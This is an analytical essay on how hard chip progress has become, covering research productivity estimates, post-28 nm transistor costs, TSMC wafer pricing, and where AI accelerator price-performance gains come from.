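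This illustration assumes that one simple formula holds for an industry far smaller than the real one. The result is also sensitive to λ. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.15, frozen research effort gives a 2,600-fold increase instead of a 1,000-fold one. In both versions, progress continues for decades and steadily slows. Nearly half of the doublings would have happened without any growth in research, but the rest, which multiplied the number of transistors by more than 1,000 again, required it.

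### Harder to find, yet unusually easy

Bloom and colleagues use chips as their main example of ideas getting harder to find, but they also report that chips have milder diminishing returns than almost anything else they studied. The two findings are compatible because the first is about how much research productivity falls over time, while the second is about how much it falls for a given amount of progress.

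Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the US economy as a whole, by 6.8% a year against 5.3%. But the number of transistors on a chip grew by 35% a year, while the economy's overall productivity grew by about 1.5%. β is the decline in research productivity divided by the progress made over the same period. For chips it is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. Bloom and colleagues get 3.4 for the whole economy and either 4.5 or 7.2 for corn yields, depending on which research they include. Each doubling of transistors per chip therefore made the next doubling about 15% harder (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). Doubling the whole economy's productivity would make further growth at the same rate about ten times harder (2^3.4 ≈ 10.6). The only β in their table lower than the one for chips is for one of two measures of cotton yields, where research productivity rose.

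Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research quickly. The economists suggest that demand for better chips grew fast enough to make the extra research worthwhile, since many other industries use them.

One weakness of the comparison between fields is that β depends on the units of progress. Engineers could just as well count the transistors that fit along a line as those that fit in a square. Halving the spacing between transistors doubles the first count and quadruples the second. Using the first count, the same history of research would give an r of 2.5 instead of 5, and a β of 0.4 instead of 0.2. That β would still be low compared with corn's, but the r of 5 for transistors cannot be applied to other measures of hardware progress without adjustment.

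### Which companies count

Many chip companies do research unrelated to fitting more transistors on a chip. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues built "narrow" series, which weight each company's research by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. At Intel, this share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. A "broad" series counts all the research of specialist chip companies and applies the patent shares only to conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. Some versions also halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer companies that focus on memory chips or chips for televisions and cars.

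| Research counted, 1971–2014 | Rise in research inputs | Change in research productivity per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | −4.8% | 7.2 |
| Narrow, conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | −5.6% | 6.2 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | −6.8% | 5.2 |
| Broad, conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | −7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | −13.6% | 2.5 |

The Intel figure mostly reflects the growth of one company that was tiny in 1971, so it is a poor guide to the industry. In the other series, r ranges from about 4.6 to 7.2.

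The choice of wage series matters less. College graduates may have become less exceptional as more people went to college, so their average income may understate how much pay has risen for a researcher of constant ability. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, therefore added one percentage point a year to wage growth, and in a separate test replaced wages with GDP per person. Research productivity still fell, by 5.8% a year in the first test and 5.6% in the second, and β still rounded to 0.2 in both.

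The economists' own estimate has changed by more than that. An early draft by Bloom and colleagues, from January 2017, estimated that the number of researchers had risen 75-fold and that productivity had fallen by about 10% a year. By the same arithmetic, r would have been about 3.5. The September version put the rise in researchers at 18-fold, as did the published paper.

The blog Nintil questioned whether the companies in the data belong together. Broadcom and Analog Devices, for example, have large research budgets, but it is doubtful that either ever set a record for the number of transistors on a chip. Intel dominates the recent totals, and its research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while that of its rival AMD rose only 2.4-fold. AMD nevertheless improved its processors far more in the following years, so Intel may have become worse at research without the problems becoming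 much harder. However, AMD's spending understates the research behind its processors, because AMD had stopped manufacturing its own chips and relied on TSMC's research as well.

To separate manufacturing from design, Nintil then counted only TSMC and the equipment makers. Their spending rose 15-fold from 1995 to 2015, or 8.1-fold after dividing by wages. Nintil concluded that this matches the narrow series and that the original result stands. But the narrow series took 43 years to rise 8-fold, while this group's wage-adjusted spending took only 20. The group's research inputs doubled three times while transistors per chip doubled about ten times, so r was a little over 3. (Nintil treats the 35% as an ordinary annual rate and gets a 404-fold increase in transistors, which would make r slightly under 3.) Focusing on the companies that shrink transistors therefore makes diminishing returns look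 steeper than in the baseline.

### Does spending measure effort?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that the 18-fold figure could disappear altogether. They make it do so in four steps:

1. Counting only semiconductor research, as in the narrow series, reduces 18 to 8.
2. Semiconductor patents also cover solar cells, sensors and other devices. If half of the recent ones have no bearing on the number of transistors per chip, 8 becomes 4.
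3. If software companies drew away the most gifted people, so that the typical chip researcher has a quarter as many ideas, 4 becomes 1.
4. If older and more bureaucratic companies make research twice as difficult, 1 becomes 0.5, and ideas have become easier to find.

Guzey and colleagues present this as a robustness test. They consider it extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. The first two steps are reasonable, although the second relies on a guess. Together they would raise r to about 11 and lower β to about 0.09.

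The third step is much weaker. Guzey and colleagues support it with studies of mathematically gifted children, in which those in the top 0.25% were about six times as likely to later obtain a patent as those just inside the top 1%. They infer a fourfold loss of ideas if the typical researcher ranks half a percentile lower. Bloom and colleagues expect wages to capture some of this loss, because less talented researchers are paid less and so research spending rises more slowly. Guzey and colleagues reply, fairly, that nobody has shown that pay tracks talent this closely.

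If companies become less efficient as they age, as in the fourth step, the industry needs more people for each doubling even if improvements have not become inherently harder to find. This inefficiency is a reason hardware progress cannot continue with fixed inputs, unless someone reforms or replaces the slow companies.

In their reply, which Guzey and colleagues published with the critique, the economists ask whether anyone believes that the same number of researchers of constant quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. This is a sensible defence of the direction of their result, but it does little to settle whether the increase was 18-fold or 4-fold.

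Another objection concerns the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues treat an idea as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead added a fixed *number* of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold, because chips gained transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971 with only 18 times the researchers. The research equation is consistent with both definitions. Whenever β lies between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more transistors than before but a smaller percentage. With β = 0.2, the number of transistors added per researcher grows as A^0.8, which is about 63,000-fold for a million-fold rise in A. The two sides therefore disagree only about the definition. Self-sustaining growth means growth at a constant percentage rate, so Bloom and colleagues' definition is the relevant one here.

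A broader study suggests that the difficulty may be in turning ideas into growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found that patents per unit of research input have been rising on average across US firms, while firm growth, after accounting for patents, has declined. Their data cover firms in general. Even if chip companies follow the same pattern, their patents contribute to the loop only if they improve chips.

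### Help from other fields

Chip-making also draws on research that no chip company pays for, such as university physics or advances in materials. Bloom and colleagues argue that such spillovers cannot explain the decline they find in research productivity, because useful outside discoveries would make chip researchers look more productive. However, Bui (2025), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a set of slides on the published paper, adds that unmeasured inputs would exaggerate the decline if they grew more slowly than the measured ones.

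If much of the early work took place in universities and government laboratories and then moved into companies, company budgets would have grown faster than total research, and the true r would be above 5. If outside research grew faster than company research, the true r would be lower, because outside research would have produced some of the doublings credited to chip companies. In either case, r describes what happened when company research and everything around it grew together. A loop that expanded only company research, while the rest of science stood still, would probably make less progress for the same increase in research.

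### Transistors are not the product

In *Eroom's law strikes again* (Soft Machines), Richard Jones accepts the broad argument but objects to using the number of transistors to measure output. Users want computing power, and its growth slowed when Dennard scaling ended, even though the number of transistors kept doubling. According to data from a standard textbook, processor performance grew by 52% a year until 2003, 23% a year until 2011, and only 9% a year from then to 2014. Jones divided the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending by this growth and found that the cost of doubling performance rose by about 18% a year.

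This implies a much lower r. If the 18% annual growth held from 1988 to 2014, the cost of doubling performance itself doubled about 6.2 times, while performance doubled about 11.8 times. With λ = 1, β is then 6.2/11.8, or about 0.5, and r is about 2. Adjusting for wages instead of prices would raise r slightly.

Other measures also give a lower r than transistor counts do. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculation using the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity, which is its output relative to all the labour, capital and materials it uses. By this measure, research productivity fell by a factor of 5 to 13 from 1975 to 2011, according to the table that Bui reproduces. In the appendix, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 0.3, which corresponds to an r of about 3.

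The processor performance series probably understates progress, the opposite error from transistor counts. The textbook series ends in 2014 and mainly reflects general-purpose processors. Chip designers have since used their additional transistors in AI chips, which run thousands of simple calculations in parallel. Jones expected rising research costs to stop the doubling of processor power soon, with the next doubling costing more than $100 billion, and wrote that the half-century of exponential growth had ended. But the price-performance of AI chips has continued to double about every 2.5 years.

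### A rough update for AI chips

Price-performance is closer than transistor count to what matters for the feedback loop, because it determines how much computation a research budget can buy. A doubling every 2.5 years is 0.4 doublings a year. To get r, we divide this by the number of times research inputs double each year.

The growth of those inputs is uncertain. Intel alone spent $12 billion on research in 2015, according to Soft Machines, but AI chips also depend on Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories and the machines that ASML and others build. The table therefore assumes that research inputs have kept growing since 2015 at rates from earlier periods, and shows the r that each rate implies. The last column gives the improvement in price-performance over ten years if research then stopped growing, with λ = 1. If the current pace continued, the improvement would be 16-fold.

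| Assumed growth of research inputs | Per year | r for price-performance | Ten years with research frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the narrow series, 1971–2014 | 5% | 5.7 | 10-fold |
| As in the baseline, 1971–2014 | 7% | 4.1 | 8-fold |
| As at TSMC and equipment makers, 1995–2015 | 11% | 2.7 | 7-fold |
| As at Intel, 1971–2014 | 15% | 2.0 | 6-fold |

The third row is probably the best guide, because it covers the companies that do the manufacturing research and the most recent period. It makes an r of about 3 a reasonable central guess, though values from 2 to 6 are possible. If the AI boom pushed research up by 20% a year after adjusting for wages, r would be only about 1.5.

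Price-performance adds to the uncertainty because it also depends on sellers' profit margins and on the precision of the arithmetic, which designers can reduce only so many times. Research also takes years to reach the market, so a recent surge in budgets would lower r at first, even if the extra research later improved hardware.

A lower r also means the feedback loop has to be stronger to sustain growth. The required φ is 0.2 when r is 5, about 0.33 when r is 3, and 0.5 when r is 2.

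## Has the cost per transistor stopped falling?

For about fifty years, each new generation of chips made transistors cheaper. That decline in cost slowed sharply around 2012, after the 28 nm node, and many people in the industry believe it ended there. The slowdown is well documented, but people still dispute whether the cost per transistor then stayed flat or kept falling by a few percent a year. The answer depends on the kind of chip, how many the designer orders and which wafer prices one accepts. At the newest nodes, N2 and A16, the cost is probably rising.

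Advances in manufacturing used to make transistors cheaper, which benefited everyone who bought computers, including chip researchers. If the cost per transistor stops falling, a new node helps the feedback loop only if designers can get more computation out of transistors that cost the same.

### What a new node has to achieve

A new node lowers the price of a transistor only if density (the number of transistors per unit area) rises by more than the wafer price. If the yield stays the same,

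change in price per transistor = change in wafer price / change in density

Density used to double with each node, but recent gains are much smaller. TSMC gives a gain of "more than 1.15 times" for N2 over its 3 nm node, N3.

TSMC does not publish wafer prices, so the figures here come from unnamed sources in the trade press. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) gives two versions. In the first, an N3 wafer costs about $20,000 and an N2 wafer $30,000. The wafer price then rises 1.5-fold while density rises 1.15-fold, so each transistor costs 30% more (1.5/1.15 = 1.30). In the second, which TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025) also gives, N2 still costs $30,000 but N3 already costs $25,000 to $27,000, so the price per transistor changes by between −3% and +4%. Nobody outside TSMC and its customers can settle which version is right.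 In both, moving a full node from N3 to N2 has not made transistors noticeably cheaper to buy.

TSMC's density figure is for a typical mixture of 50% logic, 30% SRAM (fast memory built into the processor) and 20% analog circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. Logic shrinks more than the rest, so a chip with little memory gains more. For the step from N5 to N3E, a version of N3, TSMC advertises 1.6 times the logic density, but AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* lists only about 1.3 times for the mixed chip. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm fab costs* cites rumours that N3E wafers cost about 35% more than N5 wafers. On those numbers, the cost per transistor fell 16% in pure logic and rose 4% in a mixed chip.

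TSMC promises only 7–10% more density for A16, the node after N2. A16 wafers could cost up to $45,000 each, according to a report in the Taiwanese newspaper China Times cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*. This is a rumoured list price, and large customers negotiate their own.

| Step | Wafer price | Density | Price per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E, logic only | × 1.35 | × 1.6 | −16% |
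| N5 to N3E, mixed chip | × 1.35 | × 1.3 | +4% |
| N3 to N2, if N3 costs $25,000–27,000 | × 1.11–1.2 | × 1.15 | −3% to +4% |
| N3 to N2, if N3 costs $20,000 | × 1.5 | × 1.15 | +30% |
| N2 to A16, at the rumoured price | × 1.5 | × 1.07–1.10 | +36% to +40% |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation, which makes the recent steps look slightly worse than they are. When density gains are this small, inflation can also determine whether the cost per transistor rises or falls. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®– Moore’s Law broken?* points out that 4% inflation adds up to 8.2% over a two-year node. If density grows by only 7%, the cost per transistor rises even if the manufacturing process becomes no more complicated.

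### The break after 28 nm

The first complaints came from companies that buy wafers. Flamm recounts that around 2012, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom said publicly that their manufacturing costs at foundries were falling more slowly or not at all. Nvidia and AMD then skipped the 20 nm node for their graphics chips and stayed on 28 nm for five years, although the industry was used to a new node every two years.

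In *28 nm* (Or-Bach 2014), the chip executive Zvi Or-Bach concluded that 28 nm was the last node of Moore's law, because later transistors would be smaller but no cheaper. He combined a GlobalFoundries chart of rising lithography costs, an Nvidia chart of rising wafer prices, and estimates by the consultancy IBS that the wafer prices cancelled most of the gain in density. Or-Bach's company, MonolithIC 3D, promotes stacking circuits vertically as an alternative to shrinking them, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion. But others reached the same conclusion. A follow-up, *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* (Or-Bach 2016), cited a Samsung slide predicting that 28 nm would have the lowest cost per transistor of any node. Samsung was selling more advanced nodes at the time and had little reason to say so.

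Later evidence from chip designers supports this. *Cost of transistors*, a page of teaching notes on computer hardware, reproduces figures that the chip designer Marvell showed investors in 2020. In those figures, the cost of 100 million logic gates fell quickly with each node down to 28 nm and then stopped falling. Or-Bach reports that Milind Shah of Google said in a 2023 course at IEDM, a leading conference on transistor technology, that cost scaling had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat". Up to 28 nm, each new node had cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%. On Shah's chart, transistors at the newest nodes cost about the same as at 28 nm or slightly more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*.

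These charts are less independent than they seem. Both of Or-Bach's articles rely on IBS estimates, and neither Marvell's chart nor Shah's comes with a published method. But Google and Marvell buy wafers, so their staff know the prices that outsiders have to guess.

Flamm's price indexes provide a separate check, because they come from sales data. The Bank of Japan's index of memory chip prices fell by 29% a year from 2005 to 2011, but by only 14% a year from 2011 to 2016. A quality-adjusted index of foundry wafer prices fell by 16% in 2005 and 8% in 2010, which suggests that the slowdown began before 28 nm. The official US index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year in the late 1990s, but by only 3% a year in 2011–2015.

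Prices can stop falling because sellers keep more of the savings, and Intel was deliberately raising its profit margins after 2010. This makes the microprocessor index the weakest of these measures, and it is also disputed. The economists Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argued that Intel's list prices became misleading after 2006 because buyers got growing discounts on older models. Counting only new models, they found that quality-adjusted prices were still falling by about 40% a year. Flamm compared shop prices for 163 Intel processors with their list prices and found no change in the relationship after 2006. That makes hidden discounts less likely, although large computer makers negotiate prices that neither side could observe. The decline in memory and foundry prices also slowed, which Intel's discounts cannot explain.

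The newest estimate goes further and has the cost doubling. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) describes a model by the market-research firm Creative Strategies of what it costs to make a billion transistors on a large AI chip. The modeled cost is about $5.4 at N5 and about $11 at A16, with a plausible range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens. Costs are roughly flat through N3E and rise at N2 and A16. The model's inputs are unpublished, and Bajarin is more confident that costs are rising than in the exact figures.

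The reported prices allow a rough test. The wafer price rises 2.65-fold, from about $17,000 at N5 to $45,000 at A16. The density gains for mixed chips multiply to about 1.6 (1.3 × 1.15 × 1.07 to 1.10), so the price per transistor would rise by 60–65%. The model's doubling would also require worse yields at A16 or a smaller density gain for large AI chips than for TSMC's typical mixture. Both are plausible, but the A16 price is a rumour, so the test supports a large increase without confirming its size.

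### Why wafers became so expensive

Moving to larger wafers used to hold down processing costs. The last such move, to 300 mm wafers, came around 2002. Intel expected another, to 450 mm, at its 22 nm node, but it never happened. From then on, nothing offset the rising cost of each step.

Several of those steps became more expensive because, after 28 nm, the densest patterns were too fine to print in one exposure with the ultraviolet light foundries used, which had a wavelength of 193 nm. Engineers split such a pattern across two masks and printed it in two passes. In the interview *Is believing in Moore's Law science or religion?*, the Intel engineer Kaizad Mistry, summarising a colleague, said "You spend twice as much to pattern that layer". Finer patterns needed still more passes. As early as 2013, McKinsey consultants named repeated patterning as a reason that cost reductions could flatten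 below 28 nm.

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, can replace several of these passes with one. It arrived years late, so foundries had to build more than one node mostly without it. It removed some of the cost of repeated patterning, but each machine costs about $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware.

Memory cells are a different problem, because they reduce the density gained instead of raising the wafer price. Or-Bach cited estimates that SRAM filled more than 65% of an average system-on-chip (a chip that combines a processor with most of a device's other functions) and would shrink by a factor of only 1.1 over the two nodes after 28 nm, while logic shrank by a factor of 4. Suppose that a chip is 65% SRAM, 25% logic and 10% input-output circuits that don't shrink at all. Its new area is

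0.65/1.1 + 0.25/4 + 0.10 = 0.75

of the old one. Fourfold denser logic makes the whole chip only a quarter smaller, and the chip becomes more expensive if the wafer price rises by more than a third. The forecast for SRAM was too pessimistic. By Or-Bach's own later account, memory cells kept shrinking until the 5 nm node. Since then the problem has been real, and designers have begun to put memory on separate chips made at older, cheaper nodes.

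Transistors have also changed shape. In a flat transistor the gate lies on top of the silicon, and at very small sizes it can no longer stop current from leaking underneath. The FinFET reduced this leakage by standing the silicon up as a thin fin with the gate around three sides. At N2, TSMC replaced the fin with a stack of thin silicon sheets, each surrounded by the gate. Each new shape controls leakage better but takes more steps to build. A16 then moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front for signals. The foundry has to thin the wafer and process its other side, but A16 uses 15–20% less power than an improved version of N2 at the same speed, a saving that matters more to AI companies than the extra density.

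These changes also mean that foundries can reuse less of their existing equipment. According to Bajarin, they could reuse 60–70% of their tools at the last major transition, but that share is falling sharply with the new transistors and backside power.

Finally, AI chips are unusually large, which lowers their yield. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and the share of good chips is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With D = 0.1, the yield is 90% for a chip of 1 cm² but 45% for one of 8 cm², which is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print. At the same wafer price, each working transistor on the large chip then costs twice as much. Designers reduce this loss by switching off faulty sections and selling the rest of the chip, but a new node usually starts with more defects, which lower the yield of large chips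 most.

### The case for a continued decline

Intel long insisted that its own transistors were still getting cheaper. *Moore's Law* (Holt, 2016), a conference paper by the head of Intel's manufacturing group, accepted that the cost per unit area was rising faster than before. Intel compensated by shrinking transistors more than usual at each node, so that the extra density offset the cost of the extra patterning. Intel's 2015 figures show that between 22 nm and 14 nm the cost per square millimetre rose by 29%, but the cost per transistor still fell by 38%. In 2017 another Intel executive said that the cost per transistor was falling slightly faster than its historical rate, according to VentureBeat's *Intel*.

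There are good reasons to distrust these figures. In 2012 Intel showed investors costs falling by about 30% a year in the early 2000s and by about 18% a year after 2007. In 2015 it put the early declines at only 12–18% a year, which made the latest node look like an acceleration. Flamm thinks Intel had switched from the density of its real chips to a theoretical density that ignored the space taken up by wiring. Larger cost reductions per node also took longer to achieve. Intel forecast a further 41% reduction at 10 nm, but by 2018 it expected about four years between that node and the previous one, which works out to roughly 12% a year even if the forecast was right.

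Intel's claims about its own costs could still have been true, because it made so many copies of each design. A set of masks for a 14 nm chip cost $10 million to $18 million, by the estimates Flamm cites, and processing a wafer cost about $6,000 to $10,000. If a company makes 5,000 wafers from one set, the masks add $2,000 to $3,600 to the cost of each wafer, but if it makes only 500, they add $20,000 to $36,000, at least twice the cost of processing. In a graph reproduced by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, the cost per transistor keeps falling for a product that sells 100 million units but is much flatter for one that sells 300,000. Some of the charts that show costs rising after 28 nm probably include mask and design costs, which would help to explain why they disagree with manufacturers' own figures.

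PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* objects that a flat cost per transistor doesn't fit retail prices. Nvidia's GK104 graphics chip of 2012, made at 28 nm, has 3.5 billion transistors. Its successor AD104, from TSMC's 5 nm family, has 35 billion, but graphics cards with the newer chip do not cost ten times as much.

This argument fails for shop prices because the silicon is a small part of what a card costs. Both chips cover about 295 mm², so roughly 200 fit on a wafer. A 28 nm wafer cost about $3,000 in 2014, according to TechSpot's *TSMC could charge over $30,000 for each 2nm wafer*. That is about $15 per chip before yield losses, so a tenfold increase in the wafer price would add only $135 per chip.

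But the same two chips are evidence against Shah's flat line. According to 2020 estimates reported by TechPowerUp, a 5 nm wafer cost about $17,000, which works out to $85 a chip. Nvidia therefore got ten times as many transistors for less than six times the money, so each transistor cost about 43% less. The cost per transistor fell 5% a year over the eleven years between the chips. If the 28 nm wafer had cost $5,000 when the first chip came out, the decline would be 9% a year.

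Live in the Future, a website that combined published wafer prices and densities, also finds that the cost per transistor fell about 9% a year from 28 nm to N3, then rose 22% at N2. It is a weak source, partly because it relies on advertised densities. For TSMC's 5 nm node it uses 171 million transistors per square millimetre, but the AD104 has only about 120 million. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* traces the higher figure to people multiplying a marketing claim by the density of the previous node.

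For large, high-volume chips, the cost per transistor therefore seems more likely to have fallen by 5–9% a year between 28 nm and N3 than not to have fallen. That is still far below the historical 20–30%, and it implies a much lower return to research than the r of about 3 for price-performance. If research inputs grew by 11% a year, as they did at TSMC and the equipment makers before 2015, they doubled every 6.6 years, while the cost per transistor took 7 to 14 years to halve. That gives an r of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, or somewhat more after inflation. By this measure, each halving of cost needed more than a doubling of research. However, some of that research made transistors faster and more efficient, which the cost per transistor doesn't reflect.

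The estimates for N2 may also exaggerate how much harder manufacturing has become, because they use the foundry's price rather than its cost. TrendForce cites a report that N2 will be more profitable for TSMC than N3. If TSMC kept half of a $20,000 N3 wafer as gross profit and 55% of a $30,000 N2 wafer, its cost per wafer would rise from $10,000 to $13,500, and its cost per transistor would rise by 17% instead of 30%. These margins are invented, and IBS put the increase in wafer cost at the full 50%, so the true increase in cost per transistor could be anywhere from 17% to 30%.

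Costs also fall as a node matures. The average yield of N2 test chips rose from about 35% in April 2023 to 70% in March 2024, according to SemiWiki, which halved the cost of each working transistor before the node entered production. Comparing a new node with a mature one therefore makes the new one look worse than it will after a few years. In the past customers could expect a share of these savings, but recently they have not received one. TechPowerUp reported that the price of a 4 nm wafer was set to rise from $18,000 to about $20,000, which for some clients was 25% more than in early 2021.

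### Price rises in 2026 and 2027

Prices have since risen further, mostly because demand for AI chips exceeds what foundries can make. TSMC planned single-digit increases for its 3 nm to 7 nm nodes in 2026. For 2027 it plans another 5–10%, plus 10–15% on orders beyond the customer's forecast, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*. *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%*, published by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in October 2026, relayed a Korean report of a further 6–8% on the most advanced wafers, on top of 10–20% already decided. Together, these increases would raise the price of a $30,000 wafer to $35,000–$39,000.

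TSMC says it bases its prices on long-term strategy and not on short-term market conditions, as quoted in 박's *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다* (2026). Its costs for materials, equipment and new factories abroad are rising, and AMD has said that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost 5–20% more than the same chips from Taiwan. But one would expect a surcharge on unplanned orders from a company that is short of capacity. The increases also apply to the 28 nm node, whose technical problems TSMC solved over a decade ago. Across the industry, TrendForce expects the steepest price rises for 8-inch wafers, an even older technology, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026).

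None of this is evidence that transistors have become harder to shrink. When the price of an existing node rises by 10%, each transistor costs 10% more even though the technology hasn't changed. Full factories may even lower TSMC's cost per wafer, because they spread fixed equipment costs over more wafers. If N3 and N2 prices rise together, the comparison between the two nodes barely changes, but comparing an N3 price from 2023 with an N2 price from 2027 would make N2 look far worse than it is.

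Prices raised by scarcity can fall once new factories open, though the experts TechSpot cites expect shortages until at least 2028. N2 and A16 transistors will still take extra steps to build. TSMC's next node, A14, will have more than 20% higher logic density than N2, according to TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*. Even for pure logic, a wafer price increase of the same percentage would keep the cost per transistor from falling.

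## Why has computing kept getting cheaper?

Computing has kept getting cheaper mainly because engineers have learned to get more arithmetic out of each transistor. Between 2023 and 2025, AI chip performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, much faster than transistors had been getting cheaper. But some of the design ideas behind this gain can yield almost no further improvement, and in 2026 a memory shortage made AI hardware more expensive.

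### What the 49% measures

The estimate comes from Epoch AI, which published it in August 2026. It covers 24 chip models, with prices in 2025 dollars, and the formula for each quarter is

price-performance = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Each model therefore counts in proportion to the money spent on it. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Comparing only the first and last quarters, which differ by a factor of 2.5, gives about 40% a year.

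Nearly all of the growth in price-performance came in the second half of the period. Until mid-2024 it rose by only 6% a year, because most of the money went to one Nvidia chip, the H100. Nvidia then introduced its Blackwell generation, and by the end of 2025 two Blackwell models, the GB200 and GB300, made up 79% of spending. They offered 1.8 and 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, and average price-performance roughly doubled in a year.

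Three years of data therefore include only one full change of generation, which is weak evidence for a long-run rate. The slower estimate, a doubling every 2.5 years, uses more than a decade of data. If the faster rate lasted while research inputs grew by 11% a year, the return to research, r, would be almost 4 instead of about 3.

"Performance" here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits (binary digits) in each number. Nvidia's A100 chip can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers or 1,248 trillion on 4-bit numbers, according to a 2022 ACM talk by Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist. Multiplying each rate by the number of bits gives about 5,000 trillion in all three cases. Switching to shorter numbers therefore does not by itself raise performance on this measure, even if an AI model works just as well with them.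 Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) instead counts only 32-bit operations, which leaves out the faster arithmetic that modern AI training uses.

Peak performance can also differ a lot from what users get. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, reports that better software alone made existing A100s up to 2.5 times as fast on standard training tests. The 49% figure excludes such gains, as well as the costs of electricity and the rest of the server. It also uses one representative price for most models, so it misses later discounts.

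### More arithmetic from each transistor

Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, but has about 200 times the peak performance. Epoch AI calculates that it gives 37 times as much performance per dollar, which is about five doublings in nine years.

Cheaper transistors explain only a small part of this. If their cost fell by 5–9% a year, a dollar bought 1.6 to 2.3 times as many after nine years. That leaves a factor of 16 to 23 to explain. Faster transistors and changes in Nvidia's profit margin may account for some of it, but most of it must come from designs that do more with each transistor.

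**Shorter numbers** save the most. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so multiplying 32-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much work as multiplying 8-bit ones. Dally reports that in real circuits, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes about 16 times the energy and 12 times the chip area of an 8-bit one. AI models can use short numbers because they add up many products, so small rounding errors partly cancel out.

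**Matrix units** reduce overhead. Before a processor can multiply numbers, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers. This takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed to multiply and add 16-bit numbers. AI models spend most of their time multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), so Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two small matrices at once. It does far more arithmetic for the same overhead, which falls to 22% of the energy used for the arithmetic itself. The total energy for a given amount of arithmetic falls about 17-fold.

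Matrix units first appeared in the V100, the P100's successor, and together with other changes they raised peak performance from 21 to 125 trillion operations a second. Starting from the P100 therefore makes the performance gain to the GB300 look larger. Measured from the V100, it would be about 34-fold instead of 200-fold.

**Sparsity** means skipping multiplications by zero. Engineers can often set many of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to zero without much loss of accuracy. The A100 and later chips can skip these zeros and double their peak speed, but only if two of every four weights are zero.

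**Larger packages** put more silicon into each chip. Nvidia's B200 joins two dies (separate pieces of silicon), each as large as a lithography machine can print, and software uses them as one processor. This doubles the chip's performance but also the amount of silicon Nvidia pays for. The savings are indirect, because data moves faster and with less energy inside a package than between packages.

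**Faster memory** reduces the time that arithmetic units spend waiting for data. Fetching a 32-bit number from ordinary memory takes more than 170 times the energy of multiplying it. This is why high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in an AI chip's package, sits right next to the processor. From the A100 to the B200, memory speed rose fourfold, from 2 to 8 terabytes a second, while peak 8-bit arithmetic rose eightfold. The difference matters most for inference, the use of a trained model. Epoch AI notes that memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic does, and for that work the B200's advantage is closer to fourfold than eightfold.

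### Nvidia's breakdown of its gains

Dally attributed a roughly 1,000-fold gain over ten years to four sources. A year later, in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), he extended the calculation to the B200 and found a gain of about 5,000-fold over 12 years.

| Source of gain | 2012 to the H100 | 2012 to the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× |
| Matrix units and other complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
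| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Die size | – | 2× |
| All together | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Manufacturing accounted for only slightly more than one of the ten doublings in the first column, even though Nvidia moved from 28 nm to 5 nm chips in that time.

Both totals count the peak number of operations that one chip can do per second during inference, regardless of its price. An operation on 4-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers, and the later totals assume that the model has the right pattern of zeros (sparsity). Counting bit-operations and excluding sparsity, as Epoch AI's scores appear to do, reduces the 5,000-fold gain to about 320-fold, and a factor of two in that came from adding a second die rather than from better technology. Energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold by Dally's figures, which implies that the B200 draws about four times as much power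 as the 2012 chip.

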